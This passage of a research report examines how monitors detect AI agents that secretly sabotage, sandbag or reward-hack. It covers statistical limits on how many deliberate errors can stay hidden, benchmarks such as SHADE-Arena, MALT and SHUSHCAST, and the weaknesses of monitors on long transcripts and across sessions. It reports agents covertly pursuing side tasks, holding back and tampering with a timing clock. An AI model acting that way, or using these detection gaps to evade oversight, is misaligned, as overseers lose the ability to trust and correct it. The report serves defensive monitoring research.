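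The saboteur's average score over all episodes is higher by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 standard deviations. The average of n independent scores has a standard error (its typical random deviation) of 1/√n. The shift reaches three standard errors when 0.015√n = 3, which gives n = 40,000. The agent has sabotaged about 2,000 episodes by then. An alarm set at exactly three standard errors would still miss the saboteur half the time. Meeting the earlier requirements of 1% false alarms and 90% detection takes about 58,000 episodes.

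The inverse-square rule also means that a better monitor would need fewer episodes. If it doubled the shift to 0.6 standard deviations, 10,000 episodes would be enough to reach three standard errors.

Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution, and scores from successive steps of one task depend on each other. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns such scores into a test with a known false-alarm rate. It studies agents that answer questions or solve mathematics problems in several steps, with a second model scoring the work after each step. The aim was to stop runs that would end in a wrong answer.

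The method learns from past runs to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one, and it updates this ratio at every step. To set the alarm, it finds the highest ratio each successful run reached in a separate sample, then chooses a limit that few of those runs exceeded. With the paper's settings, guaranteeing a 1% false-alarm rate would require a sample of at least 765 successful runs.

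The researchers tried it on six datasets with three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, they allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores with a simple limit | 84% | 60% |
| Raw scores with a limit from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Flagging 31% of good runs may be acceptable to save computing time, but that rate would be far too high for accusations of sabotage. The method also tests steps within a run, not patterns across runs. Its limit would be easier to adapt to sabotage than its ratio. Setting the limit requires only honest runs, which companies have in abundance, but learning the ratio requires examples of sabotage, and realistic ones are scarce.

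### Rare episodes with stronger signals

Averaging scores works well when many episodes each carry a little evidence, but badly when only a few carry stronger evidence. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 episodes, 50 of them sabotaged, and the sabotaged episodes score 2.5 standard deviations higher on average. The overall average rises by only 1.25 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. Looking for a single extreme score is not much better. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%, the threshold would have to be about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean for normal episodes, and about half the time none of the 50 would reach it.

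The number of fairly high scores is more revealing. An honest agent would have 13 or 14 scores above 3 standard deviations on average, compared with about 29 for the saboteur. An honest agent would reach 29 less than one time in a thousand.

Higher criticism is a test built on such counts. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. In the story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring, in standard errors, how far the observed share of significant results is from the expected share.

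Donoho and Jin extended this to a whole range of significance levels. Each score first becomes a p-value, here the share of honest episodes that would score at least as high. Then for every level t up to some maximum, the test calculates

√n × (share of p-values at or below t − t) / √(t(1 − t))

and takes the largest result. Nobody has to know in advance how rare the sabotage is or how strongly it affects the scores. Donoho and Jin also found that the most revealing limit can be well above the typical score of the affected episodes, up to twice as far from the honest average, because honest scores become rare there even faster.

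They proved that for large n the test succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even one given the signal's rarity and strength in advance. For a given rarity, every method fails below a certain signal strength. If a saboteur affects 10 episodes in 10,000, that boundary is a shift of about 2.1 standard deviations, although the formula is only a guide for samples of this size. Their theory covers signals in fewer than about √n of n episodes. In the earlier example, 5% of 40,000 episodes is 2,000, far above the √n of 200, so the plain average is the right tool.

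Higher criticism may show that some episodes are bad without identifying them. It also requires knowing accurately how often honest episodes produce extreme scores. In the example, 0.135% of honest scores exceed 3 standard deviations. If the true share were 0.3%, an honest agent would produce 30 such scores and the signal would disappear.

### The square-root limit

If an honest model fails each task with probability p, its error count over n tasks varies by about √(np(1 − p)). Sabotage that adds about that many errors is hard to distinguish from this normal variation, but sabotage that adds many more becomes visible.

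| Tasks | One standard deviation of the honest count | Deliberate errors that the fixed test catches 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 | 81 |
| 100,000 | 69 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 218 | 790 |

A saboteur that does a hundred times as much work can hide only about ten times as many errors. The fixed test has a 9% chance of detecting an agent that keeps its excess errors to one standard deviation, however many tasks the agent does.

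A better test of the same outcomes can't remove this limit. Total variation distance restricts a monitor reading n outcomes just as it restricts one reading a single transcript, so the monitor's ability to detect sabotage depends on how that distance grows with n. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, studied this growth for hidden radio messages. A sender, Alice, transmits to Bob over a noisy channel while a warden, Willie, listens and tries to tell whether she is transmitting. They proved that Alice can covertly send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel. If she tries to send more, either Willie detects her with near certainty as n grows or Bob can't read the message reliably.

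Their argument also works for error counts:

1. As with a single transcript, the best test's false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to 1 − TV.
2. TV is hard to calculate for many observations, but it is at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.
3. For independent tasks, D simply adds up, so n tasks give n times the D of one task.
4. For a small gap δ, the D of one task is about δ²/(2p(1 − p)). It depends on the square of the gap.

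Combining these steps gives a TV of at most about k / (2√(np(1 − p))), where k = nδ is the expected number of deliberate errors. If k is a fifth of the standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)), TV is at most about 0.1 and no test of the outcomes can exceed a balanced accuracy of 55%. This limit allows about 4 deliberate errors in 10,000 tasks and 44 in a million. The square root comes from the fourth step, and Bash and colleagues point out that the same property explains a similar law for messages hidden in images.

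The other half of their proof shows that Willie needs only a simple detector, which measures the average power on the channel and doesn't require knowledge of Alice's code. A monitor can do the equivalent for an agent by counting its errors, which will eventually reveal any steady excess.

The comparison is imperfect because Alice must get a readable message to Bob, while a saboteur needs no one to decode its errors. The number of hidden errors also doesn't measure harm. Finally, the limit depends on a known baseline. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) notes that Alice can send at a constant rate if Willie is unsure how noisy his channel is. Similarly, if an honest agent's error rate could be anything from 4% to 6%, no number of tasks would expose a saboteur that errs 6% of the time.

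### When nobody can check the outcome

The calculations so far assume perfect grading. If the checker finds only half of all errors, the two agents' recorded error rates are 2.5% and 3%, and the fixed test needs about 13,500 tasks instead of 6,600. If the checker also marks 5% of correct work as wrong, the recorded rates are 7.25% and 7.7%, and the test needs about 44,000 tasks. False alarms do more harm here than missed errors because they add random variation that doesn't help distinguish the two agents.

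One remedy is to have experts thoroughly check a random sample of tasks. The test still needs about 6,600 checked tasks, so if the experts check one task in ten, the agent will have done 66,000 tasks and made 660 deliberate errors by then. The agent must also be unable to predict which tasks will be checked, or the sampled work may not represent the rest. A larger sample doesn't help much with open-ended research, where experts may disagree about whether an idea was poor or merely unlucky. The remaining option is to use suspicion scores, which require more episodes.

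### Correlated episodes

Tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together because they share difficult code or a confusing instruction, so fifty of them provide less evidence than fifty unrelated tasks. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the fixed test needs about 23,000 tasks.

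Ignoring the correlation is worse than correcting for it, because the count varies almost twice as much as the test assumes and the false-alarm rate rises from the intended 1% to about 10%. Treating each project as one observation avoids this error if there are enough projects. For suspicion scores, the review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites versions of the method for correlated noise and strong dependence.

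Betting tests can handle correlation in another way, because they don't require independent tasks. But each bet has to be fair given everything that has happened so far. If an honest agent has just failed twice on a difficult project, its chance of failing again may be 15%, so a bet that assumes 5% is no longer fair. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) lets the standard be a range of probabilities that can change with the history. The bettor may offer only bets that are fair for every probability in the range.

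In their example, an agent walks along a line and a model predicts that it will reach the cell it is aiming for with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure has an average return of at most 0.995 within that range. If the true probability is 95%, the average return is 1.065 and the bettor's wealth tends to grow. The researchers tested their monitors in 925 cases across 23 simulated environments and found that they generally detected a mismatch sooner than earlier designs. A wider range protects against false alarms but makes the bets less sensitive to a mismatch. Someone also has to supply the range, which is much harder for a software project than for a walk along a line.

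### Harm in the tasks that matter

A test of the overall error rate counts a typo in a chart label the same as a flaw in a safety evaluation. If the agent with the 6% error rate makes all its deliberate errors in safety research, raising the error rate there to 15%, a separate test of that research needs only about 100 checked tasks, compared with 6,600 for all its work. The obvious remedy is therefore to test the most important work separately and check more of it.

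Zhou and colleagues propose an audit for when nobody knows where the harm is. It uses earlier results to choose which case to check next. The audit tests the hypothesis that the system meets a minimum standard in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. If that is true, the auditor can't expect to profit from betting on failures in any group, however it chooses its bets, so the false-alarm guarantee holds.

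They tested this on a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The standard was 83%, which the system met overall but missed in at least one category. The auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the text which kinds of case were likely to fail and checked more of those. It detected the failure more often, and with fewer checks, than audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

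In a second experiment, the team simulated a model that did poorly on some chemistry questions. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 answers to expose it, because the failures were large. A category with 58% agreement falls 25 points short of the standard, while the 6% agent differs from an honest one by one point.

In the simulation, audits with fixed sampling plans often passed the faulty model because they rarely sampled the places where it failed. Zhou and colleagues also proved that a valid test can't do better than chance at declaring the auditor's search unsuccessful before the budget of checks is used up. The weaknesses in both experiments stayed in place during the search, and an agent that moved its errors around would be harder to detect.

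### Many tests at once

Running many tests increases the chance of a false alarm. A company that runs 200 separate tests on honest agents, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, should expect two false alarms, and has an 87% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. The fixed test for the 6% agent then needs about 13,300 tasks instead of 6,600. That is a moderate increase for 200 times as many tests, although each test has to collect its own tasks.

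A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The e-BH procedure does this with e-values. To keep the rate at 10% across 200 tests, it finds the largest number k for which at least k tests have e-values of 2,000/k or more, and flags those k tests. It flags a single suspicious agent only if that agent's e-value reaches 2,000, but it flags ten agents if each reaches 200. Gauthier and colleagues showed that with equal weights this approach never raises its first alarm later than the strict correction. It suits a company deciding which projects to investigate, since a few wasted investigations are tolerable, but the stricter rule is safer when the company is considering accusing one particular agent.

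The e-BH guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other, which is useful when many of them draw on the same episodes. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied e-BH to systems that use one AI model to look for patterns in another's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes. They tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For existing methods that relied on a language model's judgement, they estimated that 40% to 95% of the reported discoveries were false.

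Half the queries were used to find patterns and the other half to test them on new data, followed by e-BH. This split lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target on average, though the rate stayed above the target on some tasks. It also produced 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries.

Part of that loss occurs because e-BH needs the maximum number of patterns in advance, and setting it too high makes every test stricter. The team's method, DISCO, adjusts to the number of patterns it tests. In its basic form, the part of the system that chooses what to test next receives only a rough grade of the evidence so far, which prevents it from favouring results that are due to luck. Each pattern also gets a limited number of rounds. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

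The patterns in these experiments were harmless, such as the colour of cats in generated images, but a monitor that uses a language model to read thousands of trajectories and report anything suspicious does the same kind of search. Its reports are hypotheses, and testing them requires episodes that the model had not read when it generated the reports.

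## Experiments with monitors that read whole trajectories

When no program can grade an agent's work, the statistical tests depend on suspicion scores, which a person or a model must assign by reading the record. Recent experiments usually use a language model. Researchers check whether it gives higher scores to trajectories with known misconduct, often planted, than to honest ones.

Martin and Roger (2026) note in *Classifier Context Rot* that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is as much text as several novels. Earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens.

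### Four ways to read a long record

The simplest design gives one model the task description and the whole transcript and asks for a single score. The model sees every step, so it can in principle connect a file written at step 40 with the command that runs it at step 400, but it may overlook things in a long transcript. If the transcript is longer than the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), the model can't score it.

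Cutting the transcript into windows solves the size problem. METR did this when it tested monitors on MALT, a set of agent transcripts described below. It repeated the first five messages in every window so that the task was always included, and it asked the monitor for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Scoring windows separately requires a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the highest. It also prevents the monitor from linking steps in different windows. The step that writes the file and the step that runs it may each look ordinary on their own. Overlapping the windows helps only if the steps are close together.

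A third design summarises the run in layers. One model summarises each window, another summarises groups of those summaries, and so on until the result is short enough for a final model to judge. The final model sees an outline of the whole run but not the details, which is where a deniable error would be. For example, "Cleaned the data and reran the analysis" is a fair summary of a step whether or not the cleaning dropped the last day of data. The final model can't recover what a lower layer left out unless it can go back to the original text.

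A related design passes on original steps instead of summaries. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, call it extract-and-evaluate and credit it to Arike and colleagues. One model reads the whole trajectory and picks out suspicious steps, and a second reads only those steps and gives the score. The second model can read closely because it has little to read, but it never sees steps the first model didn't pick out.

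The fourth design gives a model investigative tools. The model can search the record for every use of a file, open the relevant passages and perhaps rerun the code, so it can check a suspicion as well as score it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), which proposes a system for correcting agents that drift off course, notes that reliable judging may require a model with such tools, at a substantially higher cost. The proposed system instead converts the trajectory into a structured form, which it checks with fixed algorithms. An investigating model may leave most of the record unread, so it needs suitable search terms, and cumulative sabotage offers few obvious ones. Two investigations of the same record may also follow different leads and reach different conclusions.

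### False alarms that add up over the steps

Suppose a monitor scores each step separately and flags a run whenever it flags any step. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of honest steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 2.5% of honest runs of 25 steps, 39% of those with 500 steps (1 − 0.999^500), and 86% of those with 2,000 steps. To flag only 1% of honest 500-step runs, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest step in 50,000.

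In practice, false flags tend to cluster, because an unusual but legitimate project can trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. If they came in groups of five, the same number of flags would affect only about 10% of the 500-step runs. The share of runs affected would still rise with run length.

A single holistic score avoids this problem because the monitor makes only one decision per run. If one honest run in a hundred scores above the threshold, the false-positive rate is 1%, whatever the number of steps. The honest runs used to set the threshold must be similar in length to the monitored ones, since scores can shift as transcripts grow. The monitor can also take context into account, such as an explanation at step 60 for a strange command at step 40. However, one bad step among 499 ordinary ones may barely affect the score, and a reviewer can't tell from the score alone which steps to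 check.

A monitor that scores each step can also keep a fixed false-positive rate per run, if its limit is set using the highest score from each of many honest runs. Longer runs then need a higher limit, so the monitor misses more sabotage instead of raising more false alarms. Another option is to add up all the step scores. The table below compares the two rules for a 500-step run, assuming that honest scores are independent and follow a bell curve and that each rule flags 1% of honest runs.

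| Sabotage in the run | Detection rate using the highest step score | Detection rate using the sum of step scores |
|---|---|---|
| One act that raises its step's score by 4 standard deviations | 46% | 2% |
| Fifty acts that each raise a score by 1 standard deviation | 5% | 46% |

As with scores over many episodes, adding up scores within a trajectory is suited to detecting many weak signs of sabotage, but not a single strong one. Most experiments plant a single act, so a team that chooses its rule for combining scores by benchmark results may choose one that detects cumulative sabotage poorly. A monitor that judges the trajectory as a whole follows no explicit rule, so only an experiment can show whether it adds up weak signs or mostly reacts to the strongest one.

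### SHADE-Arena

SHADE-Arena, a benchmark published in June 2025 by researchers from Anthropic, Scale AI and other institutions, measured how well agents could carry out hidden tasks and how well monitors could detect them. It has 17 pairs of tasks, each made up of a main task and a hidden one. In one pair, the agent has to work out from a user's emails how much she owes her friends and pay them, while secretly sending $5,000 to a stranger. The tasks took about 25 steps on average. According to Anthropic, the monitor was given no information about the hidden tasks. It read the transcript and gave a suspicion score out of 100, and in the main experiments a score of 80 or more counted as detection.

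The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.87. To detect 80% of the side tasks, it would have had to flag more than 20% of honest runs. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports that human readers with the same transcripts and instructions reached only 0.65, although they spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript. They were reading raw logs of somebody else's task, and an engineer who knows the project and can search the files might do better. Still, the result suggests that simply adding a human reader is a weak safeguard.

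Scale AI reported that detection became nearly perfect when the monitor could read the agent's private reasoning. Many agents mentioned the side task in that reasoning, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 did so in every example it studied. After further training on a small set of transcripts, GPT-4o matched or exceeded some stronger models that had no such training. All of these models are now old, so the results show where monitoring started but are weak evidence of what current models can do.

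### MALT

In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to check the monitors it was already using in its evaluations. The set contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. In some runs the agents misbehaved without being prompted to, including 103 runs with reward hacking. In another 1,505 runs, METR instructed the agent to behave in ways related to sandbagging, such as sabotaging the task or giving up early. Reviewers confirmed 1,014 runs as honest. METR presumed another 8,229 runs were honest without reviewing them, and it left these out of its monitor tests because it expected about 6% to be mislabeled.

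The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that a 5% false-positive rate was about the most its staff could review during an evaluation. At that rate, the best detection rates were 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. Some monitors still missed obvious cases. For example, o4-mini gave a suspicion score of 0 to a run in which the agent had tampered with the clock that timed its code.

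Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, but it made them worse at detecting sandbagging. A reward hack has to appear in the code or commands, whereas an agent can decide to hold back without any visible action. The reward-hacking result is less certain because that comparison used only a few runs with visible reasoning. METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning in four ways, for example by making it vaguer or mixing several languages. The monitors did about as well as before, so they apparently did not depend on clear, complete prose.

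The sandbagging figures warrant more caution than the reward-hacking ones. METR found no severe sandbagging in its existing runs, so all of the severe examples came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was instructed to sandbag. The agent often mentioned those instructions in its reasoning. To remove this clue, METR had another model change phrases such as "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", so in many of these runs the monitor could read an open statement of intent. METR advised against relying on transcript monitors to catch real sandbagging, which may look harmless in a single transcript.

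### METR's monitorability evaluations

In January 2026, METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, a prototype test of how easily monitors can detect an agent's hidden activity. The test combined six main tasks with nine side tasks. The main tasks ranged from looking up an election result to completing a machine-learning exercise, and the side tasks ranged from counting odd numbers in a list to solving a puzzle that would take a person about two hours. The monitor read the whole transcript once and estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing something other than its assigned task. METR set a separate threshold for each pair of agent and monitor so that 5% of honest runs exceeded it.

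More capable monitors detected more side tasks, and more capable agents went unnoticed more often. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's predicted fairly well how often the agent went unnoticed. A company that monitors its best agent with a cheaper, less capable model will therefore probably miss more side tasks than one whose monitor is as capable as its agent.

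The value of reasoning differed between the two agents METR compared. The figures below are averages across several monitors for runs in which the agent completed its side task.

| Agent | Detection rate without reasoning | Detection rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

METR had the full reasoning for GPT-5 but only summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may explain part of the difference. The sets of runs also differed, so the two rows are not directly comparable. METR first reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, then corrected it to 28 in July 2026.

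Even the corrected figures are imprecise. About 120 honest runs were available for setting a threshold, so the six most suspicious ones determined where it fell. Some of METR's confidence intervals were around 50 percentage points wide. The test also gave a suspicion score of zero to any transcript that was too long for the monitor. This affected 23% of the runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek R1, but less than 4% for any other monitor. Limited context windows therefore explain part of the oldest monitors' poor performance.

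Monitors often described the unrelated activity correctly but judged it harmless. GPT-5, one of the strongest monitors, detected nearly every run with the longer or more obvious side tasks. Its misses tended to be runs in which the agent could work out the answer in its hidden reasoning and write only a number or a few words to a file. METR doubted that any monitor could reasonably be expected to catch those runs from the visible record. In that respect, they resemble subtle sabotage more than the other runs do.

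### Accuracy on longer transcripts

Monitors can be less accurate on longer transcripts even when they have enough evidence. Xu tested this in *The Oversight Gap* with simulated sessions in which the leaked detail appeared halfway through. The sessions were designed so that a monitor reading only one transcript could do no better than guess, so Xu also gave seven models a second run of the same request, with another customer's data changed, and told them to compare the two answers. With both runs, average balanced accuracy fell from 90.0% on a single exchange to 86.3% at 16 turns.

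The models differed more than that small decline in the average suggests. As Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns, five of the seven held steady or improved by up to nine points. The other two, Mistral 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points. They went from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. The sessions were artificial and the models are no longer current, but the experiment is a good reason to test each monitor at the lengths it will have to read.

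Martin and Roger tested more recent models on much longer texts. They took transcripts in which an agent disables a firewall and put 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work in front of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The monitors' instructions resembled those that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions so that each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of honest transcripts. They did not measure this false positive rate precisely, so their comparisons between transcript lengths are more reliable than those between models.

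Detection was worst when the action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning detected only 5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also did worse than on short transcripts, but its detection rate fell much less. Running the monitor repeatedly as the transcript grew also helped, because at some point the action was recent. But each check requires another reading and gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm.

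Other remedies had narrower effects. Inserting a reminder after every tool call helped monitors find obvious harmful commands, but not the subtler firewall cases with 300,000 tokens of ordinary work on both sides. Training GPT-4.1 on transcripts with inserted one-line attacks improved its detection of similar attacks, but did not significantly improve its detection of the firewall cases, in the statistical sense. Martin and Roger tested only misconduct confined to a short stretch of the transcript, and suggested that misconduct spread over the whole transcript could be even harder to detect.

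One experiment did include an act divided into parts. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) extended SHADE-Arena's bank-transfer task to more than 50,000 tokens and added four kinds of violation. In one, the agent splits a large forbidden payment into three smaller ones with ordinary messages in between. In the other three, it pays an address with one letter changed, pays the wrong person, or uses money from a budget the user had ruled out. Monitors rated each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average scores of violating runs with those of matched honest runs.

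For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the averages nearly disappeared above 50,000 tokens. The decline was steepest for the split payment and the altered address, while the other two violations were hard to distinguish at any length. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes gave honest runs higher scores than violating ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to rate 100% of the split-payment transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

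In Martin and Roger's experiment, long transcripts made monitors miss real misconduct, whereas in this one they also made monitors suspect honest work. The tests used different instructions and very different transcript lengths, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a threshold set on short transcripts can miss misconduct or flag honest work when applied to long ones.

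### Collecting the evidence first

Yang and colleagues improved their monitors by dividing the work between two models. The first read the transcript and wrote a neutral list of relevant facts, such as payments and recipients, and the second judged only the list. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the average scores then exceeded 1.5 points for most violations, even in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. The neutral wording also prevented the refusals over split payments, but it sometimes hid that anything was wrong, so the second model gave those payments low suspicion scores.

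The researchers had also told the first model what kind of fact to extract, with separate instructions for each of the four violations, much as Xu told monitors to check whether a value was of the right kind. The test shows that a prepared list helps when someone already knows what to look for. It was also small, with 20 trajectories for each combination of length and position.

Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to give monitors more general help. They used 1,037 trajectories in which Claude Opus 4.6 combined system administration with one of four hidden side tasks, such as stealing passwords or weakening a firewall. They deliberately made the test difficult by using trajectories that earlier researchers had refined to look less suspicious and stripped of all the agent's reasoning, and by using six cheap models much weaker than the agent as monitors.

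Software added notes to the steps of a transcript before the monitors read it. Some notes linked steps that used the same file, so that a monitor did not have to track where a program came from. Others marked patterns that security scanners detected, or actions outside a list of permitted operations that a model had written from the task description. The links are the most relevant to cumulative sabotage because they can connect steps that look ordinary on their own.

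Adding the notes to extract-and-evaluate raised the AUROC of all six monitors, with the largest gain, 0.21, for the weakest. At a 5% false-positive rate, detection improved for five of the six, by up to 19 percentage points. Ben-Levi and colleagues singled out Qwen3.6-Flash's detection rate of 51.8% as impressive, but it still missed nearly half of the cases.

The second model's quality mattered much more than the first's. In a smaller test with 400 trajectories, the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger Qwen3.6-Flash in one stage or both.

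| Model that picks the steps | Model that judges them | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 51% |

The second model reads only a few steps, so a company could use a stronger one without paying for it to read the whole transcript. Averaging five judgements from Qwen3.6-Flash, rather than using one, raised detection further, from 51% to 60%.

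To learn why monitors failed, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 classify 1,200 failures from the version without notes. In 621 cases, the monitor missed the harmful action entirely. In 34, it found only part of an act spread over several steps. In 273, it described the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation, and in 272 it identified the misconduct but gave it too low a score. Adding the notes corrected between 21% and 32% of the failures in each group. Most of the remaining failures were errors of judgement about evidence the monitor already had.

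Those errors of judgement are likely to be a greater problem for cumulative sabotage. A monitor that accepts an innocent explanation for stolen passwords is clearly wrong, but the innocent explanation for a coding error is usually correct, so a monitor that always rejected it would flag a lot of honest work.

### One hidden act and many deniable ones

Most of the planted acts in these experiments are not part of the assigned task. Paying a stranger is not part of settling a user's debts, for example, so a monitor can detect the payment by comparing the agent's actions with what it was supposed to do. METR's instructions for SHUSHCAST called for almost exactly this comparison. It is much less useful when an agent does its assigned work slightly badly.

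MALT's sandbagging runs are closer to cumulative sabotage because the agents failed at the task itself, but those agents were following instructions and often wrote down their intentions. The split payments that Yang and colleagues used are closer in another way, because the monitor has to combine several steps. However, adding up three payments reveals a clear rule violation, which combining three ordinary-looking bugs does not.

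Suppose a monitor nevertheless performed as well on the 6% agent as the best monitor did on MALT's sandbagging runs, detecting 78% of the trajectories with a deliberate error and flagging 5% of the rest. Over 10,000 tasks, it would flag 78 of the 100 sabotaged trajectories and 495 of the others, or 573 in total. An honest agent would receive about 500 flags. The difference is more than three standard deviations, so the total would be good evidence against the agent even though 86% of the flags were false. If the monitor detected only 10% of the deliberate errors, the total would be 505, which is too close to 500 to distinguish from chance variation.

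The detection rate for deniable errors is therefore important, and none of these benchmarks measures it directly. Their results could understate how well monitoring works in general, because newer models may be better at reading transcripts and METR did little to improve its monitors' instructions. But they probably overstate how well monitors would detect cumulative sabotage, because the planted acts are easier to recognise and most of the transcripts are shorter than those from real work. A more direct test would give monitors deliberate and accidental errors of the same kind, in equally long transcripts from the same tasks, and measure how often they could distinguish them.

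## Experiments that link evidence across sessions

A monitor can read every transcript correctly and still miss harm that an agent has divided among several. Experiments on this problem are newer and smaller than those on single transcripts, and most concern outside attackers who misuse an agent rather than an agent that sabotages its own work.

### How harmless sessions combine

A session can build on an earlier one only through something stored outside the agent's context, such as a file, a database entry or a page of shared notes. Suppose a research agent sabotaging an experiment writes in the project notes on Monday that the sensors are unreliable on the last day of each month. On Thursday, a new session reads the notes and leaves those days out of the analysis. A monitor that judges each transcript alone has little reason to flag either, because Monday's contains only a remark about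 data quality and Thursday's contains an analysis that follows the project notes. The monitor could flag the sabotage if it had evidence that the agent wrote the note itself and that nothing in Monday's session supported the claim about the sensors.

This can work even if Thursday's agent is honest. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that corrupt shared state can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent trusts the shared store.

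A monitor therefore has to record where stored information came from and keep that record after the session ends. *Agent-Warden* (2026) does this for files by recording reads and writes in the kernel, the core of the operating system. In one test, a background process tried to read a file tens of seconds after the agent's main task ended, and the system still connected the attempt to the agent's earlier write. The connection lasts only as long as the operating system keeps its own record of the file in memory, so it may not last several days. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead labels data and saves the labels between sessions. In its example, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast on day 1, and a new session uses it in a report on day 4.

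*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that labels can be lost when a language model paraphrases and combines its inputs, and that treating everything derived from a suspect source as suspect could prevent much of the agent's useful work. Storage that reveals tampering can show that an entry has changed but not that its content is harmful, so it wouldn't flag Monday's note, which nobody altered after the agent wrote it.

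This kind of tracking helps when one session's output feeds into another. But the agent with the 6% error rate may make its deliberate errors in tasks connected only by the agent itself. In that case, a monitor can only count the errors or add up its suspicion scores.

### CSTM-Bench

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for detecting attacks that outsiders spread over many sessions with an agent. In some of its 26 types of threat, the requests escalate gradually. In others, parts that look unrelated cause harm only in combination, or sensitive information passes through a harmless-looking summary on its way out. Some scenarios also include text aimed at the monitor.

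Each scenario gives the agent one of seven roles, such as code reviewer or customer-support assistant, and a short policy on what it may and may not do. This policy is the benchmark's fixed standard for violations, and an attack is a sequence of requests that leads to one. Attack scenarios average about 24 sessions, about four of which contain part of the attack. Most sessions are a single long message.

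Each of the two sets has 54 scenarios, made up of 26 attacks (one of each type), 14 scenarios of ordinary work and 14 of legitimate work that resembles an attack. A monitor that flags any of the last 14 has raised a false alarm. These 14 follow two patterns. In one, a long series of routine approvals ends with a request for one more. In the other, separate agents receive halves of an instruction that look coordinated when read together.

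Azarafrooz calls the first set the dilution set, because it tests whether a monitor can find the attack among benign sessions. In this set, at least one session in each attack looks suspicious by itself. For the cross-session set, a second model reworded suspicious sessions to look ordinary in isolation, but kept details such as file names, web addresses and tool names. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions, and the rest stayed unchanged. Both sets use the same benign scenarios.

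### Three ways to read the same sessions

Azarafrooz compared three monitors, which the paper calls readers. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reach a verdict.

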